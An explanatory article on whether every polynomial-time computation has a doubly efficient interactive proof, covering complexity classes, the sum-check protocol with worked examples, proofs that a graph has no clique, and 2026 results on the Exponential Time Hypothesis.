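# Does every polynomial-time computation have a doubly efficient interactive proof?

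## Interactive proofs in which the honest prover is also efficient

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering a series of questions. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random and has no reason to trust the answers. Computer scientists have studied such proofs since the 1980s as part of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them.

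In a doubly efficient interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim about an ordinary computation, such as "this program, run on this input, outputs yes". The honest prover, which is the prescribed strategy for convincing the verifier of true claims, may do only a polynomial amount of work, and the verifier may do little more than read the input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced the idea in *Delegating Computation* (2008) and asked which polynomial-time problems have such proofs. Researchers have since built them for computations that parallelise well and for computations that use little memory. Whether every polynomial-time problem has one is still open. The question comes from pure theory, but *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on AI safety, builds a method for overseeing AI systems on these proofs.

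### Time, memory and depth

The input is n bits long. The time T of a computation is the number of steps it takes, and its space S is the number of bits of working memory it uses, not counting the input. A configuration consists of the memory's contents, the machine's place in its program and its position in the input at a given step. Writing one down takes about S bits, so there are about 2^S of them. A deterministic machine that repeats a configuration loops forever, so if a computation halts, T can't be much larger than 2^S.

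Depth is defined for circuits, a different model of computation in which AND, OR and NOT gates pass bits to one another. The depth D of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each gate takes the previous gate's output as an input. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth amounts to running time on a machine with unlimited processors.

The running example is an input of n = 2^20 bits (128 kilobytes, roughly a small photograph) and a program that runs on it for T = n^3 = 2^60 steps, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A processor that executes a billion steps per second needs 36.5 years to finish.

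A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved within a given limit on resources. In the table, "polynomial" means at most a fixed power of n, and "polylogarithmic" means at most a fixed power of log n.

| Class | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Is the determinant of a matrix zero? Gaussian elimination gives the answer. |
| BPP | Polynomial time with coin tosses, and a chance of error of at most 1/3 on every input | Do two algebraic formulas define the same polynomial? Evaluate both at random points and compare. |
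| L | Memory proportional to log n | Does a string of opening and closing brackets balance? One counter is enough. |
| NC | Circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth | Do n numbers add up to a given total? Add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on for about log n rounds. |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory and any amount of time | Can the player to move force a win from a given position of Hex on an n × n board? |

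Each class in the sequence L, NC, P, BPP, PSPACE contains the one before it, provided that a simple algorithm can generate the NC circuits. Some of these containments follow from counting. A machine with c · log n bits of memory has about n^c configurations, so it must halt in polynomial time, and therefore P contains L. A machine that runs for T steps can write on at most T cells of memory, so PSPACE contains P.

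It is much harder to say how many of the classes differ. Theorists can prove that L is smaller than PSPACE, but not that P is. In November 2026, Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two algebraic counterparts of such classes. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that even this proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. There has been more progress in proving classes equal. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, and Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had proved the matching statement for small memory in autumn 2026, showing that coin tosses add nothing to L. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed about a week later in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

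### Completeness and soundness

The familiar kind of proof is a written certificate. Fortnow gives the example of a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every set of 300. But anyone who has the names and the friendship data can confirm that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. The opposite claim, that Facebook contains no such group, has no known short certificate.

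An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a conversation and lets the verifier toss coins. Goldreich's survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) gives the standard definition, which has two conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true, the verifier always accepts after talking to the honest prover. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows.

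A classic protocol illustrates both conditions. A prover claims that two networks with the same number of nodes are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the networks are different, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin toss, so every prover answers correctly with probability exactly 1/2.

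Repetition quickly reduces an error probability of 1/2. After k rounds with fresh coin flips, the chance of fooling the verifier every time is 2^-k, which is below one in a trillion for forty rounds. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine in *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024) that it seems reasonable to call something a proof once the chance of error is below one over the number of particles in the universe. If that number is 10^80, a common estimate, 266 rounds are enough.

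The analysis of the two networks makes no assumption about the cheating prover's strategy or speed. This is statistical soundness, which means that even a prover with unlimited computing power can make the verifier accept a false claim only with small probability. Computational soundness gives the same guarantee only against provers limited to polynomial computation. A protocol with only computational soundness is called an argument. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, and the verifier relies on nobody having the computing power to produce them.

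### IP = PSPACE and what it costs the prover

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then Adi Shamir, showed that IP equals PSPACE. It is fairly easy to show that every problem in IP is in PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can explore the conversation between prover and verifier branch by branch, like a game, taking the best reply when the prover moves and averaging over the coin flips when the verifier does. The surprise was that every problem in PSPACE is also in IP. For example, a polynomial-time verifier can check with a prover's help who wins from a Hex position, even though working out the winner may take exponential time.

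The theorem lets a verifier check any computation in time polynomial in S and n, however large T is, but the prover takes much longer. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, put the running time of the classical honest prover at 2^(S log S) or more, up to constants in the exponent. The prover is slow because of the algebra in these protocols. Its messages condense sums with exponentially many terms, one for each setting of a long list of variables, and it has to add up all the terms, including those for settings that the real computation never reaches.

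In the running example, a machine needs at least about 60 bits of memory to run for 2^60 steps without repeating a configuration. With S = 60, the exponent S log S is about 354, so the prover would take roughly 2^354 steps to prove the outcome of a 2^60-step computation. If the program used 2^20 bits of memory, the size of its input, the exponent would be about 21 million.

Even for a problem in L, where S = log n, the formula gives n^(log log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Goldwasser and colleagues noted the same problem in the older protocols, whose provers still needed more than polynomial time when the protocols were scaled down to P or even to L.

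For a long time, few people minded that the honest prover could be inefficient. Researchers wanted to know how much a weak verifier could learn, and the prover, which one line of work named Merlin after the wizard, was a means of finding out.

### A prover without magic

Goldwasser and colleagues replaced Merlin with a "muggle", J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magical powers. Cryptographers already had efficient provers, but those provers usually knew a secret. For example, someone who produces a large number by multiplying two primes can later prove things about it that would otherwise require factoring it. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to cover cases where the input comes from outside, perhaps from the verifier, and the prover starts with no other information.

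The motive for doubly efficient interactive proofs was delegating computation. Projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent pieces of a huge computation to volunteers' home computers, and a volunteer could send back a wrong result. The suggested safeguard on BOINC, the software platform behind many of these projects, was to give each task to several people and assume that most of them would answer correctly. If each result came with a proof, one volunteer per task would be enough, and the project would not need that assumption.

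If the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time, however, anyone can simulate their whole conversation in polynomial time and see whether the verifier accepts, so the problem must lie in BPP. A polynomial-time verifier can solve such a problem without a prover. For any problem in P, it can ignore the prover's messages, run the computation itself, and accept or reject according to the result. This protocol has perfect completeness and soundness, but in the running example its verifier takes 36.5 years.

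So the verifier has to be much faster than the computation it checks. Goldwasser and colleagues asked for near-linear time, which strictly means n times a power of log n. Goldreich also allows a looser reading, at most n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0. The next table compares some possible verifiers for the running example, again at a billion steps per second and ignoring constant factors.

| Verifier's work | Steps | Time |
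|---|---|---|
| Rerun the computation, n^3 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 36.5 years |
| n^2 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| n · (log n)^2 | 4.2 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds |
| n^1.1 | 4.2 × 10^6 | 0.004 seconds |
| Read the input once, n | 1.0 × 10^6 | 0.001 seconds |

Forty repetitions of the n · (log n)^2 check take about 17 seconds and push the error below one in a trillion. Although n^1.1 grows faster asymptotically, it is smaller here and stays smaller until inputs reach about 2^143 bits. The difference between the two readings therefore matters more for theorems than for practical inputs, where constant factors could matter more.

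A near-linear verifier also doesn't have time to read a complete log of the computation, which would be the obvious proof that the claimed output is correct. In the running example, that log has 2^60 entries, and reading it would take as long as doing the computation.

For some problems in P, the prover can send a solution that the verifier can check quickly. One of Goldreich's examples is perfect matching, where the claim is that a group of people, some of whom are willing to work together, can split into willing pairs with nobody left over. The prover can find such a pairing in polynomial time, and the verifier can check it in linear time. His other example is the search for a clique of some fixed size t, where the prover tries about n^t sets and sends one that works. Both are doubly efficient proofs in which the verifier sends no messages. An arbitrary program that runs for n^3 steps and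 prints "yes" leaves no such easily checked solution, so the proof needs interaction and randomness.

The definition sets a rather loose limit on the prover's running time. A polynomial-time prover might take T^2 steps, which in the running example is 2^120, far more than any real machine can perform. A proof can therefore meet the definition and still be impractical, though the definition does rule out the exponential blow-up of the classical protocols.

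The limit on the prover's work applies only to the honest prover; a cheating prover may have unlimited computing power. As Goldreich points out, the honest prover appears only in the completeness condition, so requiring it to be efficient strengthens what a protocol achieves, while restricting cheating provers would weaken it. Cheating provers are allowed unlimited power because a client who sends work to a stranger's computer doesn't know what hardware it has or what secret algorithms its owner may have discovered.

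Computational soundness also depends on unproved assumptions. The known arguments for general computations assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, which would be false if P equalled NP. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity in December 2026, believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. A statistically sound protocol would keep its guarantee whether or not P equals NP. If the definition allowed protocols that are sound only against polynomial-time cheating provers, the question would be mostly answered, because under standard cryptographic assumptions every problem in P already has an argument with an efficient prover and a near-linear verifier.

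## What exactly is being asked

Goldwasser and colleagues asked which problems in P have doubly efficient interactive proofs, and Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020) repeated the question in nearly the same words in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*. The yes-or-no version is whether all problems in P have them. Vasudevan (2021), in the lecture notes *Computational Efficiency and Delegation*, thought the answer was unlikely to be yes, because that would mean every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory.

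The question is whether every problem in P has a complete and statistically sound interactive proof in which the verifier runs in near-linear time and the honest prover runs in polynomial time.

Each problem L may have its own protocol. The prover's exponent may also depend on L, so the prover might take n^5 steps for one problem and n^50 for another. The definition has to allow this because simulating both parties solves L, so their combined running time can't be much less than that of the fastest randomised algorithm for L. The verifier's exponent, however, must stay within one fixed bound for all problems.

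If the verifier could run for any polynomial amount of time, the answer would trivially be yes, since it could ignore the prover and solve L alone. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a nontrivial result of this kind. They showed that every problem in P has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time prover and a polynomial-time verifier that needs only about log n bits of memory. This settled an older question about verifiers with very little memory, but it doesn't help with fast verifiers, because this verifier may take longer than solving the problem directly.

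### Four versions

The question has four versions. Two come from different readings of "near-linear", a third sets a weaker requirement that would still be interesting, and a fourth uses "doubly efficient" in a different sense found in some recent papers.

| Version | Verifier's time | Honest prover's time | What may depend on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | n · (log n)^a | Polynomial in n | The power a and the prover's exponent |
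| Loose | n^(1+ε), for every ε > 0 | Polynomial in n | The prover's exponent, which may also grow as ε shrinks |
| Fixed power | n^c | Polynomial in n | The prover's exponent, but not c |
| Superpolynomial | Polynomial in n | Polynomial in T, where T exceeds every polynomial in n | Both exponents |

Vasudevan's notes use the strict version. The loose one suits protocols like those of Reingold and colleagues, where the designer first fixes a small constant δ and the verifier's time includes a term that grows with n^δ. A smaller δ gives a faster verifier but requires more rounds. Goldreich puts the number of rounds at roughly exponential in 1/δ, which stays constant as n grows but rises quickly as δ approaches zero. Under the loose version, then, each problem needs an infinite series of protocols, and none of them has to be the best.

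The fixed-power version is weaker still, but far from trivial. If c = 2 worked for all of P, the verifier in the running example would take 18 minutes instead of 36.5 years, and it would still take 18 minutes if the program ran for n^10 steps. A yes to the strict version implies a yes to the loose one, which implies a yes for a fixed power such as n^1.1.

If every polynomial-time computation has an interactive proof with an n^2-time verifier, it does not obviously follow that each has one with a faster verifier. Having the prover prove that the n^2 verifier would have accepted can make verification slower. Checking this is a polynomial-time computation, so by assumption it also has an interactive proof. But its input includes the whole conversation, which may be n^2 bits long, and the second verifier would then take about n^4 steps.

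The superpolynomial version comes from *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and from Chen and colleagues, who extended the result in June 2026. Both papers measure the prover's running time against T, the running time of the computation, and the verifier's against n, the input length. Chen and colleagues cover computations that use polynomial memory and run for up to about n^(log n) steps. For an input of 2^20 bits, that is around 2^400 steps, while a verifier that runs in n^3 steps takes only 2^60.

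For problems in P, the same definition is trivial to satisfy. If T = n^k, a verifier allowed any polynomial amount of time can take n^k steps and solve the problem alone. When Chen and colleagues define the term, they note that the verifier must run in significantly less time than T, since otherwise such proofs are trivial. Their main theorem therefore concerns problems that may lie outside P and does not answer the question for P. However, a more general theorem in the same paper has implications for polynomial T when memory is small.

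Usage hasn't settled. *How to Avoid Debate*, published a month later by three of that paper's four authors, has a polynomial-time prover and an even faster verifier. A reader who sees "doubly efficient" in a title from 2025 or 2026 has to look up what the verifier's time is compared with.

The choice of machine also matters a little. Switching between standard kinds of computer changes a computation's running time by at most a polynomial factor, which doesn't affect whether a problem is in P but can affect whether it is solvable in near-linear time. Goldreich's convention is that the verifier can read any bit of the input in one step, as an ordinary computer can.

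### One test problem for each exponent

P contains infinitely many problems, with nothing obvious in common. Fortunately it is enough to look at one problem for each whole number k. Call it H_k:

*Given a program M and an input x, does M accept x within |x|^k steps?*

Here |x| is the length of x. *Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Dawar, defines the same problem for a general time limit f and calls it the f-bounded halting language. Each H_k is in P because a simulator can run M for |x|^k steps and check the result. Dawar allows the simulator a running time of about the square of the time limit.

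Suppose every H_k has a doubly efficient interactive proof, and take any problem L in P. Some program M solves L, and say it takes at most 50 · n^3 steps. The verifier for L works as follows:

1. Choose k = 4. Once n is at least 50, the program's 50 · n^3 steps fit within n^4. The verifier solves shorter inputs without help, which takes a few million steps at most, however large n gets elsewhere.
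2. Given an input x, write down the pair (M, x). To mark where M ends, write each bit of M twice, then the bits 01, then x.
3. Run the protocol for H_4 on this pair, and accept if its verifier accepts.

M accepts x within the limit exactly when the answer to L is yes, so completeness and soundness carry over. The new input is 2|M| + 2 bits longer than x, which is a constant because M is the same program for every x. If M is 10,000 bits long, a photograph of 2^20 bits grows by about 2%. A verifier that runs in near-linear time in the new length therefore runs in near-linear time in n, and the honest prover still runs in polynomial time.

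The converse also holds, because every H_k is in P. So all of P has doubly efficient interactive proofs exactly when every H_k does. This is true of the strict, loose and fixed-power versions, except that in the fixed-power version the same c must work for every k.

To prove a negative answer, a theorist would only need to show that H_k has no such proof for one value of k. Every larger exponent would then fail too. For example, if H_7 had a doubly efficient proof, so would H_5, because we can wrap the program M in a timer that stops it after |x|^5 steps and ask whether the wrapped program accepts within |x|^7. The wrapper adds little to the length of M, and on all but the shortest inputs the looser limit leaves plenty of time to run the timer.

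No single problem can replace the whole family under linear-time translations. Dawar lists as a consequence of the time hierarchy theorem that no problem in P is complete under linear-time reductions, meaning that no problem in P is one to which all the others can be translated in linear time. Roughly, the theorem shows that a machine with noticeably more time can solve more problems. In particular, for every exponent a, some problems in P need more than n^a steps. Suppose every problem in P could be translated in linear time to one problem solvable in n^a steps. The translated inputs would be at most a constant factor longer, so every problem in P would be solvable in about n^a steps, which contradicts the theorem.

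H_k is hard for a protocol designer because M can be any program, so the verifier cannot rely on M having convenient structure.

### Problems with short certificates

Some problems, including perfect matching, have doubly efficient proofs that consist of a single certificate. Goldreich calls these doubly efficient NP-proof systems. The certificate must have near-linear length, the prover must be able to find it in polynomial time, and the verifier must be able to check it in near-linear time.

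P is closed under swapping yes and no, since a program that solves a problem also solves its opposite. An answer for all of P must therefore also cover claims like "this group can't split into willing pairs". A 1947 theorem of W. T. Tutte provides a certificate for that claim too. The prover names a set of people to remove, which leaves the rest in separate clusters, and the clusters with an odd number of members outnumber the people removed. Each odd cluster needs at least one partner from the removed set, and there aren't enough. The verifier only has to find the clusters and count.

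Maximum flow works in a similar way. Imagine a network of pipes, each with a capacity, running from a source to a drain. The source feeds junction A through a pipe of capacity 3 and junction B through a pipe of capacity 2. A drains through a pipe of capacity 2 and B through one of capacity 4. The prover claims that the most the network can carry is 4, and sends two things:

- A flow of 4, with 2 units going through each junction. The verifier checks that no pipe exceeds its capacity and that nothing leaks at the junctions.
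- A cut that separates the source and A from B and the drain. Only two pipes cross it in the forward direction, with a total capacity of 2 + 2 = 4, so no flow can be larger.

The max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that such a matching pair always exists. But flow is no longer a strong example of an answer that is slow to find. Goldreich wrote in 2017, and since 2022 there has been an algorithm that finds maximum flows in almost-linear time, so under the loose reading the verifier hardly needs the prover.

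Linear programming is the general problem of maximising a total subject to linear limits. For example, a workshop earns 3 on each chair and 2 on each stool, has time to make 4 items, and has wood for only 2 chairs. The prover claims that the best possible income is 10, which the workshop can earn by making two chairs and two stools. To show that no plan earns more, the prover sends a multiplier for each limit, 2 for time and 1 for wood. Adding twice the first limit to the second gives 2(chairs + stools) + chairs ≤ 2 · 4 + 2, or 3 · chairs + 2 · stools ≤ 10, where the left side is the workshop's income. The duality theorem of linear programming says that such multipliers exist whenever there is a best value, and polynomial-time algorithms can find them.

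However, the solution can be much longer than the input. Consider a program with 1,000 variables, where the first equals 1 and each later one is double the previous one. Each constraint takes a few dozen bits, so the input is some tens of thousands of bits long. But the last variable is 2^999, and the full solution takes 500,500 bits. As the number of variables grows, the solution's length can reach roughly the square of the input's. To address this, Goldreich pads the input with filler until it is as long as the solution, which he considers natural in this context. The verifier then runs in time near-linear in the padded length, but this may still be quadratic in the length of the original input.

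For some other problems, the search does seem slow. One is 3-SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Researchers conjecture that this takes close to n^2 steps, but a prover who finds three such numbers can point to them. If no three numbers add up to zero, there is no such obvious certificate.

Every problem with a certificate of this kind lies in P and also in the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates checkable in near-linear time. Nobody can currently show that this class contains all of P, because a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, and so resolve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. If the class did contain P, and P equalled NP, then every problem in NP would have certificates checkable in near-linear time. But a time hierarchy theorem for certificates shows that some problems in NP have certificates that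 take about n^2 steps to check and none that can be checked in near-linear time. Since most theorists believe P ≠ NP anyway, this implication is not evidence that some problem in P lacks near-linear certificates.

### Why a proof for a P-complete problem isn't enough

Complexity theorists often prove a result for a whole class of problems by proving it for one problem to which all the others can be translated. Lund and colleagues and Shamir proved IP = PSPACE this way, with Shamir's protocol handling a single problem to which every problem in PSPACE translates. The translation may make the input much longer, say n^3 bits instead of n. This doesn't matter for IP = PSPACE, because the verifier may take any polynomial amount of time, and a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

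A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated to it using only about log n bits of memory. Dawar's example is circuit evaluation, the problem of computing the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from given inputs. One might hope that a doubly efficient proof for circuit evaluation would give one for every problem in P.

Circuit evaluation already has a doubly efficient proof, in which the verifier evaluates the gates in order and reads the last value without a prover's help. This takes near-linear time in the length of the circuit's description. Although circuit evaluation is P-complete, this proof doesn't settle the question for all of P, because the time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems in P can't be solved in near-linear time.

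The problem is that the translated input is longer than the original computation. A circuit that reproduces a T-step computation must contain gates for each step, and the smallest general constructions use about T log T gates. In the running example, the 128-kilobyte photograph becomes a circuit with about 60 · 2^60 gates. The verifier's running time is near-linear in the length of its input, so at a billion gates per second it would need around 2,200 years to process this circuit, compared with 36.5 years to run the original program.

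Padding produces the same effect without any circuits. If a program solves a problem L in n^3 steps, we can define a new problem whose inputs are those of L, each followed by filler until it is n^3 bits long. The new problem is solvable in near-linear time, because the program's n^3 steps are linear in the length of the padded input. If L is P-complete, so is the padded version, since a machine with very little memory can append the filler. Every problem in P, however slow, therefore has a padded version that a verifier can check without help. For the photograph, the padded file would be 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes.

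P-completeness concerns how hard a problem is to parallelize, not how long it takes on one processor. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes P-complete problems as the hardest in P because they all appear to lack highly parallel solutions. For example, one processor can evaluate a circuit quickly, but the work is hard to divide among many processors because each gate may need the output of the one before it.

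Other P-complete problems take many steps to solve. One is a game in which two players take turns moving k pebbles around a board according to a list of rules, each of which lets a pebble jump from one place to another if a second pebble is in the right position. The first player wins by getting a pebble to a goal or by leaving the opponent without a move. Berkholz (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Existential Pebble Games and k-Consistency Tests*, credits Kasai, Adachi and Iwata with showing that deciding who wins is P-complete for every fixed k of 3 or more, and that it needs about N^((k-1)/4) steps for every fixed k of 6 or more, where N is the size of the input. With 41 pebbles, this lower bound is close to N^10, and it does not depend on any unproved assumption.

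These games would be a more natural test case than H_k, and a near-linear verifier for the 41-pebble game would be a striking result. But P-completeness alone doesn't guarantee that other problems reduce to these games without a large increase in input length, so even a protocol for every k might not settle the question for P.

Berkholz's proof shows the effect of such an increase. It translates the pebble game into a different one, played on a pair of graphs, and turns an input of size N into one of size about N^3. As a result, the exponent in the lower bound for the new game is only about a third as large. Similarly, a verifier that runs in near-linear time on the new game would need about N^3 steps to check the old one through this translation.

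The shortcut would work with a protocol for circuit evaluation in which the verifier needed only a single value from an algebraic encoding of the circuit's description, and the rest of its work was polylogarithmic. To check an arbitrary program on a photograph, the verifier would then never have to write out or read the huge circuit. Each bit of the circuit's description is easy to compute from the photograph, and the encoded value is a weighted sum of those bits, so a shallow circuit can compute it directly from the photograph. The prover could therefore prove that value with Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for shallow circuits. No such protocol for circuit evaluation is known. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the verifier also needs only one value from an encoding of its input, but the rest of its work depends on the logarithm of the computation's size and grows with its depth,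 and a circuit that follows an arbitrary program step by step can have a depth of about T.

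## Shallow computations: checking cost that grows with depth

Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol checks a circuit one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, so the verifier's work grows with the number of layers. At each layer it uses sum-check, a protocol that Lund and colleagues designed around 1990. Sum-check, which is also used to prove IP = PSPACE, lets a verifier confirm the total of a long list of numbers while calculating only one such number itself.

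### The sum-check protocol

All arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, which here consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Each operation gives the remainder of the usual result after division by p. The field has |F| = p elements.

Both parties know a polynomial P in m variables, in which no variable has a power higher than d. There are 2^m ways to set every variable to 0 or 1. The prover claims that the values of P at all these settings add up to v. The protocol then runs as follows:

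1. The prover leaves the first variable open, calls it X, and adds up P over all 0/1 settings of the other variables. This gives a polynomial P_1(X) of degree at most d, which the prover sends.
2. The verifier checks that P_1(0) + P_1(1) = v and rejects if not. Otherwise it picks a random element r_1 of the field and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum over the remaining variables, with the first one set to r_1, equals P_1(r_1).
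3. The parties do the same with the second variable, then the third, until every variable has a random value.
4. The verifier computes P(r_1, …, r_m) itself and accepts if the result matches the last claim.

For example, let p = 13 and P(x, y, z) = xy + yz + zx. Each of the three products equals 1 in two of the eight settings, so the true total is 6. The table compares an honest prover, who claims 6, with a cheating prover, who claims 7, on the same random values.

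| Round | Honest prover sends | Cheating prover sends | Random value | Honest prover's next claim | Cheating prover's next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4X + 1 | 5X + 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 11X + 5 | 3X + 5 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 8X + 2 | 10X + 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

At the end the verifier computes P(5, 3, 4) = 15 + 12 + 20 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 8. This matches the honest prover's last claim, but the cheating prover's last claim was 3, so the verifier rejects that proof.

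The cheating prover couldn't send 4X + 1 in round 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, not 7. It had to send a different line, 5X + 1, which meets the true line only at X = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the next claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The prover has the same chance in each of the other rounds, so this way of cheating works with probability 1 − (12/13)^3, or about 21%.

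Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A false claim therefore turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F| in each round, and at most m · d/|F| over all m rounds. In the example, this bound is 3/13, or about 23%. This bound holds however powerful the prover is, because the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random value. With a larger field, such as the one of prime size p = 2^61 − 1, the bound for the same polynomial falls to about 1.3 × 10^-18.

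The verifier draws its random values from the whole field because, if it chose only between 0 and 1, the cheating prover in the example would escape detection with probability 7/8.

The verifier makes m short checks and evaluates P once. The prover does much more work. Goldreich counts (d + 1) · 2^(m−i) evaluations of P in round i, or nearly (d + 1) · 2^m in total. In the classical protocols for PSPACE, m is too large for the prover to be efficient. But if m is only a constant times log n, then 2^m is polynomial in n, and the honest prover is efficient.

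### Proving that a graph has no clique

A prover can show that a graph contains a clique of size t by naming the t vertices. It is less clear how to prove that no such clique exists. In 2017 Goldreich and Guy Rothblum found a protocol for this that is little more than one run of sum-check.

Here n is the number of vertices, as is usual in clique problems. The input is a table A of n^2 bits, whose entry for two vertices is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. A graph with 1,024 vertices has a table of 2^20 bits, the size of the photograph in the running example. If t = 6, there are 1,024^6 = 2^60 ordered lists of six vertices, so a program that tries them all, one per step, takes the same 36.5 years.

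For each list of t vertices, the product of the table entries for all pairs in the list is 1 if the vertices form a clique and 0 if they don't. Adding up all n^t products counts every clique of size t t! times, once for each order of its vertices. The sum is therefore 0 exactly when the graph has no clique of size t.

Sum-check needs a polynomial, and so far A is only a table. The solution is to write each vertex as a string of log n bits, and to replace A with its low-degree extension. This is a polynomial that agrees with the table whenever the variables are bits but also has values everywhere else in the field. For a table with four entries 3, 1, 4, 1, the extension is

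3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 1(1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y) + 1xy.

If x and y are bits, three of the four terms are zero and the fourth equals the right entry. Modulo 13, the value at x = 2, y = 3 is 6. If someone changes the third entry from 4 to 5, that value becomes 2. The change alters the value everywhere except where x = 0 or y = 1. So in a large field, one random point is almost always enough to tell two tables apart, even if they differ in only one entry.

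Replacing A with its extension turns the product for a list of t vertices into a polynomial in t · log n variables. The degree in each variable is at most t − 1, because each vertex belongs to t − 1 pairs. For the graph with 1,024 vertices and t = 6, the polynomial has 60 variables, each of degree at most 5, and is a product of 15 factors. The prime p has to be larger than n^t, since otherwise a nonzero number of cliques might be a multiple of p and equal 0 in the field. The prime 2^61 − 1 is large enough, and the error bound is then 60 · 5/|F|, or about 1.3 × 10^-16.

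For the final check, the verifier evaluates the extension of A at 15 points, one for each pair. Each evaluation takes one pass through the table, so the total is about 16 million additions, or 0.016 seconds at a billion per second. The prover's messages total less than three kilobytes.

The prover evaluates about t · n^t terms. If it computes each from scratch, which takes time nearly linear in the size of the graph, its total work is about n^(t+2). Saving intermediate results reduces the total to about n^t. Either way, the prover runs in polynomial time for every fixed t.

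The idea works for any problem where the claim amounts to a polynomial number of conditions, each of which applies a short formula to at most polylogarithmically many bits of the input, with a simple rule giving their positions. Goldreich calls such problems locally characterizable. For cliques, there is one condition for each list of t vertices, and for 3-SUM, there is one for every three numbers in the list, namely that they don't add up to zero. The prover then uses sum-check to show that the number of violated conditions is 0. These problems all have shallow circuits, so Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol covers them too, but this protocol is much simpler.

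### How hard clique problems are now thought to be

A proof that a graph has no clique of size t is only useful if the verifier couldn't find this out quickly without a prover. In 2017 Goldreich gave two reasons for thinking it couldn't. First, an algorithm that finds such cliques in n^(o(t)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than t, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Second, researchers conjectured that the best possible exponent was ωt/3, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In October and November 2026, results found with AI undermined both reasons.

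In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm and a proof in Lean, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of O(n · log log n/√(log n)), times a polynomial. By late November there was a simpler refutation, reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

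The speed-up is small. For 2^20 variables, with the hidden constant set to 1, the new exponent is still 97% of n. But the hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n, so even this small speed-up was enough to refute it.

Fortnow also lists two implications of the hypothesis for cliques. The first, that finding the largest clique in a graph takes 2^(Ω(n)) steps (at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0), has turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that inherit a subexponential algorithm, and Independent Set is the clique problem with edges and non-edges swapped. The second is that no algorithm finds cliques of size t in f(t) · n^(o(t)) steps, for any computable function f. It has lost its justification, but nobody has found an algorithm that violates it.

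Researchers have already proposed replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that satisfiability problems of length L can't be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and many of the old lower bounds follow from it with a slightly smaller exponent. Stefan Szeider has a more direct proposal for cliques of size t, which Molter (2026) discusses in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid has a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying all the choices takes about k^k steps. Szeider's hypothesis is that no algorithm reduces this to 2^(o(k log k)), and it implies the old n^(o(t)) bound for cliques.

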